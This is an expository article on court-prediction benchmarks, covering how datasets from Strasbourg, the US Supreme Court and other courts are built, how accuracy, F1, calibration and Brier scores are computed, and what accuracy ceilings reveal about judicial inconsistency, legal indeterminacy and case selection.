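# What court-prediction benchmarks show about irreducible uncertainty in normative judgments

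## How court-prediction benchmarks work and what they score

Legal judgment prediction is the machine-learning task of outputting a court's ruling from information about the case. Lawyers do something similar when they advise clients, and the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that the law is "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Researchers have tried to do this by computer since at least the 1960s. The field grew quickly once courts put their decisions online in bulk. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the preceding ten years. Such papers usually report a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases whose rulings the researchers already know.

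A few of those scores reach 98 or 99%, on text taken from the judgments themselves. Scores are lower when the inputs mostly predate the ruling. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) lists three earlier algorithms that predicted 70, 74 and 75% of US Supreme Court cases correctly. The paper's own newer model correctly predicted 82% of the cases in a single term, but only 74% of the individual justices' votes.

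So a good model correctly predicts roughly three rulings in four. A better model might get the rest right, or the same model might if it had more of the case file. The outcomes might also depend on which judges sat, or the law might not require either result (legal indeterminacy). A score of 75% is compatible with all of these explanations, and what it means depends a good deal on how the researchers built the test.

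### From a case to a data point

A benchmark reduces each case to an input and a label. The input is either text, such as a complaint or a statement of facts, or a list of coded variables. Many Supreme Court studies use variables because experts have coded each of that court's cases on about 240 of them in an academic database. Almost no other court has a comparable database, so researchers studying other courts mostly use text.

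The label is the court's ruling, reduced to one of a few categories. This requires choices, since a court can accept one complaint and reject another in the same judgment. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun et al., 2021) labels a human-rights case "violation" if the court found a breach of at least one right. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh et al., 2024) instead pairs each case with each article of the human-rights convention that the applicant invoked, which turns about 11,000 cases into 17,604 data points. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which covers the UK Employment Tribunal, has four labels: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other".

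Researchers must also choose when to make a prediction. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) make a new forecast each time a document is filed in a US civil lawsuit. Each forecast uses only the record up to that point, and the possible outcomes are a win for the plaintiff, a loss, or a settlement.

A benchmark trains a model on one set of cases and scores it on another. Dividing the cases at random inflates the score. Cases from one Supreme Court term share a political climate and a set of relations among the justices, as Stiglitz points out, so a model trained on some of them learns about the conditions of the term it is supposed to predict. Splitting the cases by date avoids this problem. Stiglitz trains on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tests on 2024, and Lera and colleagues train on the earliest 80% of their cases and test on the rest.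 In 2020 Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling reported an average accuracy of 75% on nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, but the averages fell to between 58 and 68% when they used past cases to predict later ones.

### Strasbourg and Washington

Chinese courts are the most studied, accounting for 78 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed. But much of the argument about the limits of prediction is based on two individual courts.

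The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Most applications end without a judgment. A single judge can reject one as inadmissible, for example because the applicant missed the deadline. From January to October 2026, the court declared inadmissible or struck out 23,207 applications and decided 3,687 by judgment, according to its *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026).

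If an application passes this first review, the court may communicate it to the government concerned. It sends a document, known as the communicated case, that summarises the facts as the applicant describes them and lists questions for the state, such as whether cramped prison conditions amounted to degrading treatment. Medvedeva and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20% of applications get this far. Communicated cases are very useful for forecasting because the court often publishes them years before it rules, but they give only the applicant's account of the facts because the state has not yet answered.

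At the European Court of Human Rights, a committee of three judges decides cases that fall under well-established case law, and a chamber of seven decides most of the others. No application starts in the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges. According to the Court's *Judicial formations*, a chamber may hand over a case that raises a serious question of interpretation or risks contradicting an earlier decision, or a party may ask for a referral within three months of the chamber's judgment. Most cases that reach judgment end with a finding of a violation. In 2025, 816 of 914 judgments (89%) found at least one, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*.

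The US Supreme Court chooses its own cases, and in recent terms it has heard between fifty and sixty a year with full briefing and argument. The side that lost in a lower court, called the petitioner, asks the justices to take the case. If they agree, both sides file briefs, outside groups may add their own, the justices question the lawyers at oral argument, and each of the nine justices votes. Researchers generally simplify a vote to "reverse" or "affirm" the lower court. Justices who think the lower court was right seldom choose to hear the case, so reversal is the usual outcome. In the term that began in October 2024, by Stiglitz's count, 65% of votes were to reverse and 73% of cases ended in reversal. Feldman (2026) puts the petitioner's historical win rate at 66% or more.

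A Supreme Court benchmark can score individual votes or case outcomes. Feldman notes that a model may predict most of the votes in a case correctly and still predict the wrong winner because it got the pivotal justices wrong.

Both courts filter cases heavily before they rule. Strasbourg rejects thousands of hopeless applications, while the Supreme Court seeks out doubtful questions. A benchmark built on either court's rulings measures how predictable the remaining cases are, which may be quite different from how predictable the law is for someone who never goes to court.

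### Identification, classification and forecasting

In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) sort work presented as "predicting" rulings into three tasks: outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation (more often called outcome classification) and outcome forecasting.

Outcome identification means extracting a court's stated ruling from the full text of its judgment. *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts* (Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues, 2021) did this to measure how often landlords succeed in evicting tenants. A search for a few Dutch keywords near the end of each judgment got 86% of the outcomes right. It failed on sentences like "at this point, eviction is not necessary", which contain the keyword but mean the opposite. A trained classifier reached 92% on a separate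 test set. Because the judgments state the outcomes, the remaining 8% is error by the model, or perhaps by the people who labelled the data, and not a sign that judges are unpredictable.

In outcome classification, researchers remove the ruling and give the model other text written with or after it, typically the facts section of the judgment. Judges know how the case ends when they write up the facts, so this text may reveal the outcome in a way no document from before the ruling could, a problem called leakage.

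Outcome forecasting uses only material that existed before the ruling. A model trained on judgments from 2000 to 2018 and tested on the facts sections of 2019 judgments is still classifying, despite the split by date, because the courts wrote those sections after they had decided. Medvedeva and McBride found data suitable for forecasting in only 12 of the 171 papers they reviewed, about 7%, and only seven of those 12 used text.

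Some of the confusion comes from the word "prediction", which in machine learning means any output for an item the model has not seen, but to a lawyer means a statement about the future. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* keeps the word because its inputs contain only facts and claims, with explicit information about the outcome removed. Removing that information is sensible, but the facts and claims still come from tribunal decisions, so the task remains classification. A ceiling on performance in this task would apply to someone reading a finished judgment with the outcome removed. It would be little guide to how well a lawyer could predict the outcome a year before the hearing.

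### Scoring ten invented cases

Suppose a model gives a probability of reversal for ten invented appeals, and predicts "reverse" whenever that probability is above one half.

| Case | Probability of reversal | Prediction | Ruling | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | reverse | reverse | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | reverse | reverse | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | reverse | reverse | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | reverse | reverse | 0.01 |
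| 5 | 0.6 | reverse | reverse | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | reverse | reverse | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | reverse | reverse | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | reverse | affirm | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | reverse | affirm | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.2 | affirm | affirm | 0.04 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here eight in ten. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Seven of the ten rulings are reversals, so always predicting "reverse" gives 70% accuracy, and the model gets only one more case right than that.

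Real scores also look less impressive beside a simple baseline. When Stiglitz reran two earlier Supreme Court algorithms on the 2024 term, they got between 72 and 75% of cases right, while always predicting "reverse" got 73%. The baseline also depends on how the dataset was built. Always answering "violation" would have been right for 89% of Strasbourg's judgments in 2025, but for only 58% of the 2019 test cases in the data of Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, who counted applications rejected on their merits as non-violations. In the civil lawsuits studied by Lera and colleagues, the most common of the three outcomes, a loss for the plaintiff, accounts for 44% of cases. An accuracy of 75% would be very good for those lawsuits, but worse than always answering "violation" for the 2025 Strasbourg judgments.

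The F1 score helps show when a model relies on predicting the common outcome. It combines precision and recall for each outcome. For affirmances, precision is the share of the model's "affirm" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of actual affirmances that it predicted correctly. The model above predicted "affirm" once and correctly, so its precision is 1, but there were three affirmances, so its recall is 0.33. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.50. For reversals the F1 is 0.88. The macro F1, which is the unweighted average over both outcomes, is 0.69, against 0.41 for "always reverse". The gap between outcomes can be much wider in practice. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reports a model with an F1 of 75 out of 100 on claims that the court upheld and 10 on claims that it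 rejected.

Unlike these measures, calibration uses the probabilities themselves. It is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The model gave five cases a 60% chance of reversal, and three of them ended in reversal, a gap of zero. It gave four cases a 90% chance, and all four ended in reversal, a gap of 10 points. It gave one case a 20% chance, and that case ended in affirmance, a gap of 20 points. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group: (5 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.20) ÷ 10 = 0.06. With real data, researchers usually group the forecasts into ten equal bands.

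The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of reversal and the outcome, counting a reversal as 1 and an affirmance as 0. Lower scores are better. The score here is 0.128, the mean of the last column. Predicting reversal with certainty in every case would score 0.30.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. If seven of ten appeals succeed, a forecaster who knows only that overall rate and gives every appeal a 70% chance has a calibration error of zero. The same forecasts get a Brier score of 0.21, where zero is perfect, because the Brier score also rewards telling the cases apart.

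### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The invented model got only cases 8 and 9 wrong. Both were among the predictions to which it assigned a 60% probability, and 60% of those predictions were correct, so its calibration in that group was perfect. This leaves open whether the two mistakes show a flaw in the model.

The two files may have differed from cases 5, 6 and 7 in some way that a better model, or the same model with more training data, would have detected. In that case, the uncertainty was reducible, or epistemic. Or the files may have been alike in every respect that could have helped, and the court still decided them differently. Then the uncertainty was irreducible, or aleatoric, and even the best possible predictor with those inputs would have said 60% and gotten both cases wrong. Neither the scores nor calibration can distinguish these possibilities, since the forecaster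 who always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated despite knowing almost nothing.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible relative to a set of inputs. If cases 8 and 9 went to a different panel of judges from the other three, the split between the five cases is irreducible for a predictor given only the briefs. Adding the judges' names may make some of the uncertainty reducible, without any change in the law or the court. Adding the finished judgment turns the task into outcome identification, where, as with the Dutch evictions, no uncertainty about the ruling remains. An accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, therefore applies only to a task with particular inputs, not to a court in general.

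Lera and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a lawsuit by the entropy of the model's forecast, which is zero when the model puts all the probability on one outcome and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. They count a case as hard when nobody can confidently predict its outcome from the public record. An insider with the parties' private information may find the same case easy to predict.

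Another limitation of entropy, which Xu and colleagues explain, is that it adds together the uncertainty inherent in a case and the uncertainty due to model error. A forecast of 60% has the same entropy whether the case is nearly a coin toss or the model has learned too little. Entropy can therefore be used to measure one kind of uncertainty only if there is separate reason to think the other is small. Their Strasbourg data were limited in size, had imbalanced labels and were subject to change over time, all of which cause considerable model error, and they chose not to use entropy to measure irreducible uncertainty.

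## What an accuracy ceiling is made of

Even a perfect predictor gets some cases wrong when its inputs do not determine the outcome. Suppose the true chance of reversal in an appeal, given those inputs, is p. Predicting "reverse" is then right with probability p, and "affirm" with probability 1 − p. The best policy is to predict the more likely outcome, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). A benchmark's accuracy ceiling is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over its cases.

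In an invented court, the inputs give one outcome a 0.95 chance in 70% of cases. In the other 30%, the likelier outcome has only a 0.60 chance. The accuracy ceiling is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845, or 84.5%. The hard cases are less than a third of the total but account for 12 of the 15.5 percentage points between the ceiling and perfect accuracy.

Reaching a high ceiling may take no skill. If every case on the invented court leans towards reversal, the majority baseline is also 84.5%. If half the cases in each group lean each way, the ceiling is the same, but the baseline is only 50%.

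New inputs can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because a predictor can ignore them. Suppose a new document divides the hard cases into two equal groups. The outcome that previously looked more likely now has a chance of 0.90 in one group and 0.30 in the other, so the average is still 0.60. The predictor will now switch its answer in the second group, making it right in 80% of the hard cases and raising the ceiling to 90.5%. If the chances were instead 0.70 and 0.50, the predictor would have no reason to switch any answer, and the ceiling would stay at 84.5%. The Brier score on the hard cases would still improve slightly, from 0.24 to 0.23. An added input may therefore carry information about the outcome even when accuracy does not change.

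The formula is hard to apply because nobody observes p. A court decides each case once, so researchers can see whether it reversed or affirmed, but not how probable that outcome was. A model's estimate of p, like its entropy, includes the model's own errors, so researchers need other evidence of how the case might have gone, such as a dissent.

### Where the missing points go

Suppose a model scores 78% on the invented court. The 6.5 points between 78% and the ceiling are model error. The remaining 15.5 points are irreducible with these inputs, but they can have several causes.

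An accuracy ceiling comes partly from missing facts. The judge may have heard a witness give evasive answers that the written file does not record. Another source is the identity of the judge, which a judge-blind predictor is not given. If a strict judge and a lenient judge would rule differently on the same file, the predictor has to be wrong about one of them. A single judge may also decide the same file differently a month later, and adding the judge's name to the inputs does not remove that source of error.

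Wrong labels also lower the ceiling, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the recorded outcome is wrong. If 2% of the labels on the invented court are wrong at random, the ceiling falls from 84.5% to 0.845 × 0.98 + 0.155 × 0.02, or 83.1%. The second term covers wrong predictions that count as correct because the label is also wrong.

Indeterminate law lowers the accuracy ceiling only if it leads judges to differ from one another or to vary from day to day. If the law permits either result but every judge on the court would choose the same one, the ruling is perfectly predictable. Indeterminacy is therefore a possible explanation for disagreement between judges, and subtracting it separately from the other items in this list would count the same lost accuracy twice. Judges can also disagree when the law is clear, because some of them get it wrong.

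### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014) distinguishes three quantities. Inconsistency is the probability that two judges would decide the same randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the proportion of cases in which the law does not require a unique result. Error is the proportion of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires.

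Inconsistency is hard to measure, even though it involves only what judges do, because in most trial courts a single judge decides each case and nobody sees what a second judge would have done. If the court assigns cases at random, researchers can compare how often each judge grants a claim, but they can't tell from these rates how often two judges would agree on the same case. Two judges who each grant half of all claims may grant the same half, grant opposite halves, or both be deciding at random.

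Still, the rates limit how often two judges can disagree. If one judge grants a share a of claims and another grants a share b, they disagree in at least |a − b| of cases and at most a + b or 2 − a − b, whichever is smaller. Fischman illustrates this with Supreme Court Justices Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who cast liberal votes in 29% and 62% of cases in the 2000 to 2009 terms. These two numbers alone allow a disagreement rate anywhere from 33% to 91%. Because the justices sat on the same cases, their actual rate can be measured, and it is 41%.

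Two judges disagree least when the more generous one grants every claim that the stricter one grants. Fischman calls such judges monotonic. For a whole court to be monotonic, all the judges would have to rank the cases in the same order of strength and differ only in where they draw the line. That is plausible for a narrow set of similar claims but much less so for a mixed docket. In discrimination cases, for example, the judges who are least receptive to ordinary plaintiffs might be the most receptive to plaintiffs who allege reverse discrimination.

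Fischman then imagines a court of seven judges who would grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60% of the claims, with each claim equally likely to go to any of them. If all seven are monotonic, two randomly chosen judges disagree in 21% of cases. The highest possible disagreement rate is 50.5%, which occurs when the judges' grants are spread as evenly as possible across the claims. Every claim would then win before either two or three of the seven judges, so no claim would be much stronger than another.

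This method seems unable to measure error or indeterminacy, since measuring either one appears to require agreement on what the law is. Fischman therefore measures them jointly. Suppose that 20% of the claims are indeterminate and that the law requires a grant in another 25%. A judge who never makes a mistake must then grant between 25% and 45% of claims. The judge who grants 10% wrongly refuses at least 15% of claims, and the judge who grants 20% wrongly refuses at least 5%. The judges who grant 50% and 60% wrongly grant at least 5% and 15%, respectively. The other three might never be wrong. Averaged over the seven judges, the error rate is at least 5.7%.

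Nobody knows whether the law requires a grant in exactly 25% of claims, so for each assumed level of indeterminacy, Fischman tries every possible percentage and keeps the one that gives the lowest error. The results form what he calls the indeterminacy-error curve. He gives the curve's two endpoints for the seven-judge court, and the points between them can be calculated from his formula.

| Share of cases assumed indeterminate | Lowest possible error rate |
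|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

If every claim has one right answer, the judges are wrong at least 12.9% of the time. If the judges never err, at least half of the claims must be indeterminate, because the strictest and most lenient judges would disagree about at least that many and both would have to be right. Any combination on or above the curve fits the grant rates, and choosing among them requires a view about law, since more data of the same kind would not help. The curve gives only minimums, so the seven judges' error rate could be much higher if, for example, the median judge is often wrong too.

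### A predictor that cannot see the judge

Fischman's article is about evaluating courts, but his arithmetic also gives a limit on prediction if we replace "what the law requires" with "what the model predicts". This is an extension of his argument, and Fischman does not derive the limit himself.

A judge-blind predictor makes the same prediction for a case whichever judge decides it. Suppose it predicts a grant in 30% of the claims before the seven-judge court. The judge who grants only 10% must disagree with it in at least 20% of cases. For the other judges, in order of increasing grant rate, the minimum is 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30%. These minimums average 12.9% across the seven judges. Predicting more or fewer grants would raise this average, because 30% is the median of the seven grant rates. So no judge-blind predictor can exceed 87.1% accuracy on this court, even with a better model or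 a more complete case file.

The max(p, 1 − p) formula gives the same number. If the judges are monotonic, the claims can be grouped by how many of the seven judges would grant them, and p for each group is that count divided by seven.

| Share of claims | Judges who would grant | Best prediction | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | grant | 1.00 |
| 10% | 6 | grant | 0.86 |
| 5% | 5 | grant | 0.71 |
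| 5% | 4 | grant | 0.57 |
| 5% | 3 | refuse | 0.57 |
| 15% | 2 | refuse | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1 | refuse | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0 | refuse | 1.00 |

The weighted average of the last column is 87.1%, which is the ceiling under the arrangement most favourable to the predictor. In the least favourable arrangement, every claim would win before two or three of the judges, so "refuse" is always the best prediction and is right 67.1% of the time, the same as the majority baseline. The true ceiling for a predictor that sees everything except the judge could lie anywhere between these two figures, and the grant rates cannot narrow the range further.

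A predictor that uses the judge's identity but nothing about the claim would predict "refuse" for the five judges who grant less than half, "grant" for the one who grants 60%, and either answer for the one who grants exactly half. It would be right 70% of the time. One that also uses the full file could reach 100% if each judge would always decide the same file the same way. Fischman assumes this but notes that his results hold for expected rates if judges vary. In that case, the 87.1% limit still holds, but the predictor could no longer be expected to reach 100%.

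Assigning a fixed number of points to "unknown judge" is also risky, because the gain from learning the judge's name varies. The name adds 2.9 points to the 67.1% baseline, but it adds 12.9 points for a predictor that already understands the claims as well as possible, on a court of monotonic judges. A small gain from adding judges' names to a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the judges are alike.

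### Nine judges and one ruling

On courts where judges sit in panels, the label usually records only the majority's decision. Suppose that nine judges hear an appeal, and each independently has a 0.6 chance of voting to reverse. The chance that at least five do so is 0.73. A predictor could therefore be right about 73% of such rulings but only 60% of the votes, and the higher figure makes the question look more settled among the judges than it is. All nine would agree in only about 1% of these cases. If a second, similar panel heard the same appeal, it would reach the opposite result 39% of the time.

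The effect grows quickly as individual judges become more predictable. If each judge votes to reverse with a probability of 0.7, the majority does so with a probability of 0.90. But real judges on a panel are not independent. They read the same briefs and talk to each other, and an argument that unexpectedly persuades one may well persuade others. Voting then removes less of the uncertainty. Stiglitz's Supreme Court model did better on case outcomes than on individual votes, but only by eight points, which is less than we would expect from nine independent votes.

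### Whether the law had an answer

The calculations so far assume nothing about what the law requires. A court could be fully predictable even if all its rulings were wrong. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case wrongly in exactly the same way. A model trained on their rulings could predict every one. Adding a third judge who decides every case correctly would make the court more lawful but harder to predict. If that judge takes a third of the docket, the share of wrong rulings and the judge-blind ceiling both fall from 100% to 67%.

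Legal scholars argued about this in the 1980s, when members of the critical legal studies movement claimed that judges could justify any result in any case from the existing legal materials. An obvious objection is that lawyers correctly predict the outcomes of many cases. Joseph Singer, a member of the movement, replied that a decision may be predictable from the judge's ideology, the customs of the community and the institution in which the judge works, even if legal arguments don't determine it. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum, 1987) accepts that this is possible but finds the explanation incomplete. Judges report that rules constrain them, and the simplest explanation for why rulings follow the rules is that judges try to apply them. According to Solum, Singer offers no comparable account of how the other factors produce the results, and doesn't explain why they wouldn't do so by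 shaping the doctrine that judges apply.

Singer's point is enough, though, to show that a high benchmark score doesn't mean the law is determinate. A low score doesn't mean the law is indeterminate either. Asylum law might be clear about what follows if an applicant's story is true, but the outcome might still depend on whether the judge believes it. Someone who reads only the file would find the case unpredictable.

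The interpretation of a ceiling below 100% therefore depends on what one thinks law is. Holmes identified law with predictions of what courts will do, which leaves no separate standard by which a court's ruling could be wrong. Fischman places this view at the end of the curve where error is zero, which implies that at least half of the seven-judge court's claims are indeterminate. On such a view, the ceiling comes close to measuring how much law there is. This measure is awkward because it rises when the predictor learns the judge's name, and few people would say that knowing who the judge is makes the law clearer.

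The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin held the opposite position, that even hard cases have a right answer, which an ideal judge he called Hercules would find. On this view, the seven-judge court is at the other end of the curve, with an error rate of at least 12.9%. The shortfall in prediction would then come from mistakes, hidden facts and differences in judges' abilities, not from gaps in the law. A model that always gave the legally correct answer would match at most 87.1% of this court's rulings, and could score lower on a benchmark than a model that had learned each judge's habits, including their mistakes.

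The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a position between these, holding that legal rules are clear and binding in most cases but don't settle others, where judges have to use discretion. A docket like this might resemble the invented court with a ceiling of 84.5%, where many cases are nearly certain and a minority are close to a coin toss. But Hart's theory doesn't require the minority to be unpredictable, because judges can use discretion in regular ways. It also doesn't justify large differences between judges. Someone who believes that only 10% of the seven-judge court's claims are indeterminate has to accept an error rate of at least 8.6%.

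Solum defends a moderate view by drawing a finer distinction. He calls the law determinate in a case if it allows exactly one result, indeterminate only if it allows every imaginable result, and underdeterminate if it rules out some results but leaves a choice among the rest. Determinate cases are easy to find, such as eating ice cream at home, which breaks no law. He thinks even the hardest case is merely underdeterminate, since the court will not award judgment to a stranger to the case. Many actual cases fall between these extremes. Ken Kress, another American legal theorist, argued in 1989 that indeterminacy is at most moderate, also on the ground that easy cases are so common.

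Fischman's "indeterminacy" covers both of Solum's weaker categories. The difference between those categories matters for benchmarks because a label has so few values. Suppose the law requires that a plaintiff win but leaves damages open within some range. The case is underdeterminate in Solum's sense, yet its label, "plaintiff wins", is fully determined. Fischman also notes that a court can reach the right result but choose the wrong remedy or give the wrong reasons. Neither error shows up in a benchmark with two possible labels. On a moderate view, one would expect the ceiling on win-or-lose predictions to be fairly high across all the situations that law governs, and the ceiling on predictions of a court's exact order to be a good deal lower.

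Fischman also distinguishes two things theorists may mean when they say the law gives no answer. They may mean that the question has no correct answer, or that it has one nobody can find. Kress also wrote about the second possibility. Prediction cannot distinguish these cases, because a correct answer that no judge or lawyer can identify will not make their decisions any more regular.

### Which disputes reach a court

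The easy cases in Solum's examples never come before a judge, so no benchmark contains them. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of how this filtering works. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model and reviews which parts of it still hold.

Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins every case on one side of it and loses every case on the other. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. Because a trial costs more than a settlement, they settle unless the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant. They go to trial if Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J, where Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates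 of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C and S are the two sides' combined costs of trial and of settlement, and J is the amount at stake.

Suppose settling would save the parties a fifth of the amount at stake, so they go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chance at 50%. If the defendant thinks it lies one standard deviation further in his favour, he puts her chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. Now suppose she thinks the case is two standard deviations short of the standard, and he thinks it is three. They put her chance at 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle. The parties misjudge the facts by the same amount in both disputes, but the error leads to a trial only when the case is close.

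As the parties' estimates become more accurate, only the closest cases go to trial, and about half of those fall on each side of the legal standard. Priest and Klein therefore predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about 50% of trials whatever that standard was, as long as both sides had the same amount at stake.

Filtering of this kind can lower an accuracy ceiling a great deal, even if the law and the judges stay the same. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 disputes are clear, with a 0.95 chance of the likelier outcome, and 100 are close, with a 0.60 chance. If a court decided them all, the ceiling would be 91.5%. If only 5% of the clear disputes and 60% of the close ones reached judgment, the court would decide 45 clear cases and 60 close ones, and the ceiling would be 75%.

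Priest and Klein's model is also an extreme example of determinate law with hidden facts. In it, every dispute has a correct answer, and the court always finds it. The uncertainty comes entirely from the parties' imperfect knowledge of where their case lies. Even so, the tried cases could look like coin tosses to an outsider.

The filtering may also affect how judges disagree. On the seven-judge court, outcomes were least predictable when every claim would win before two or three of the judges. That arrangement seems far-fetched if judges broadly agree about which claims are strong. But Fischman points out that judges might agree about disputes in general and still have no common ranking of the ones they decide, because the clearly strong and clearly weak disputes have settled. In that case the judge-blind ceiling would be closer to 67.1% than to 87.1%.

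According to Klerman and Lee, nearly every model of litigation and most of the evidence support Priest and Klein's basic claim that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. Priest and Klein's prediction of a 50% win rate has held up less well. In some later models, one side knows more than the other. If defendants know how strong the case against them is, those who expect to lose settle and those who expect to win go to trial, so plaintiffs win less often at trial than they would have across all disputes. Gelbach (2016) finds that any win rate is possible, even if both sides hold the same highly accurate beliefs. Priest and Klein also thought that 99% of disputes settled, which would leave only the closest ones for trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate nearer two-thirds, and in many other countries it is 20% or less. Settlement therefore filters disputes less than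 Priest and Klein believed, and win rates can reveal something about the law, contrary to their conclusion.

Settlement is only one of the filters. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) note in *The Trouble with Cases* that most events cause no dispute, most disputes cause no lawsuit, and ordinary lawsuits tend to end without a trial, an appeal or a published opinion. They worry that judges who make rules from the cases in front of them will mistake those cases for typical ones. In their example, a tobacco company settles two dozen claims, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the warnings were especially obvious and the smoker kept smoking after becoming ill. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called appellate cases "pathological" for this reason. A researcher who trains a model on published appeals has the same unusual sample.

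In the debate over indeterminacy, Mark Tushnet, another critical scholar, suggested that the law places no real limit on judges in any interesting case, and that every case the Supreme Court decides is interesting. Solum replied that this is circular, because the Court generally declines to hear cases where the law already gives a clear answer.

Some easy cases still reach judgment. Solum mentions defendants who benefit from delay and so resist claims they are certain to lose. Not all courts select hard cases the way the Supreme Court does. A benchmark of Strasbourg judgments includes many committee cases that were never close.

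## Benchmarks built from decided cases

Most scores in this field come from outcome classification, because courts publish their judgments but seldom the parties' filings. Leakage can raise these scores above what any forecaster could achieve.

### Strasbourg

In an early study, *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 judgments about degrading treatment, fair trials and private life, half of which found a violation. They reduced each text to counts of words and short phrases, and trained a support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight for or against a violation. Its average accuracy was 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. The result got a good deal of press, including a *Daily Telegraph* report announcing an artificially intelligent "judge". Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic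 legal judgment prediction give?*, quotes that report and objects that the system needed most of the text of the decision it was supposed to predict.

In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) built a larger set of about 11,500 cases. They trained models on judgments up to 2013, balanced between violation and no violation, and tested them on 2,998 judgments from 2014 to 2018, 66% of which found a violation. Always giving the most common answer got a macro F1 of 39.7, and a support vector machine using the facts sections got 71.8. The best model got 82.0. It was a version of BERT, a language model that normally reads only about 500 word-pieces at a time, adapted to read a long case fact by fact. Predicting which articles the state had violated was much harder, with a micro F1 (which pools all the individual predictions) of 60.0.

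Later versions of this data include about 11,000 cases and form part of LexGLUE, a 2022 collection of legal language tests. One LexGLUE task is to name the articles that the court found violated. Another is to name the articles that the applicant alleged were violated, which does not involve predicting the court's decision. As Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues point out in *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), the applicant already specifies these articles in the application.

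### China, Switzerland and India

The largest benchmark, CAIL2018, has 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases. A model predicts the relevant law, the charge and the prison term from a description of the facts. Sesodia and colleagues say that researchers, lacking alternatives, have relied on it so heavily that their models have fitted its statistical quirks instead of improving at legal reasoning.

*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) contains about 85,000 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2000 to 2020. The court dismissed more than three-quarters of the appeals. Given the facts section of each ruling, the best models reached a macro F1 of 68.5 in German and 70.2 in French, well above the 45 or so for always predicting dismissal. But always predicting dismissal was more accurate than these models, at 80.3% versus 77.1% in German and 81.5% versus 80.2%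 in French. In Italian, with only about 3,000 training cases, no model got a macro F1 above 60. Some of that shortfall is probably reducible, since the other two languages had at least 20,000 training cases each.

The Swiss scores also depend on which cases the researchers kept. They dropped appeals that the court found inadmissible and those whose main request it partly approved and partly dismissed. These mixed rulings may well have been among the hardest to predict, so removing them could have raised the highest score a model could reach.

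Among the German-language cases, the macro F1 was 82.6 for criminal law but only 53.7 for public law. Legal experts told Niklaus and colleagues that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform, which would make the rulings easier to predict. But court clerks estimated that writing the facts takes 45% of the drafting time in criminal cases, compared with about 10% in general. The criminal judgments may contain fuller facts sections, in which case the difference in scores comes from the input rather than the law.

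India's standard benchmark is the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), which Malik, Sanjay and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *ILDC for CJPE*. It contains 34,816 Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to 2020. The label is "accepted" if the court accepted at least one of the appellant's claims. The input is the judgment with the decision removed, so it includes much more than the facts. The end of this text comes just before the court's ruling, and *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) notes that it is helpful for prediction. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) proposes using only the facts, statutes, precedents and similar context as input.

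Malik and colleagues' best model was right 78% of the time, compared with 94% for legal experts, who worked on a subset of 56 cases. The experts read the judgments with the decision removed, so their score, like the model's, measures how well a ruling can be inferred from the text around it, not how well it can be forecast.

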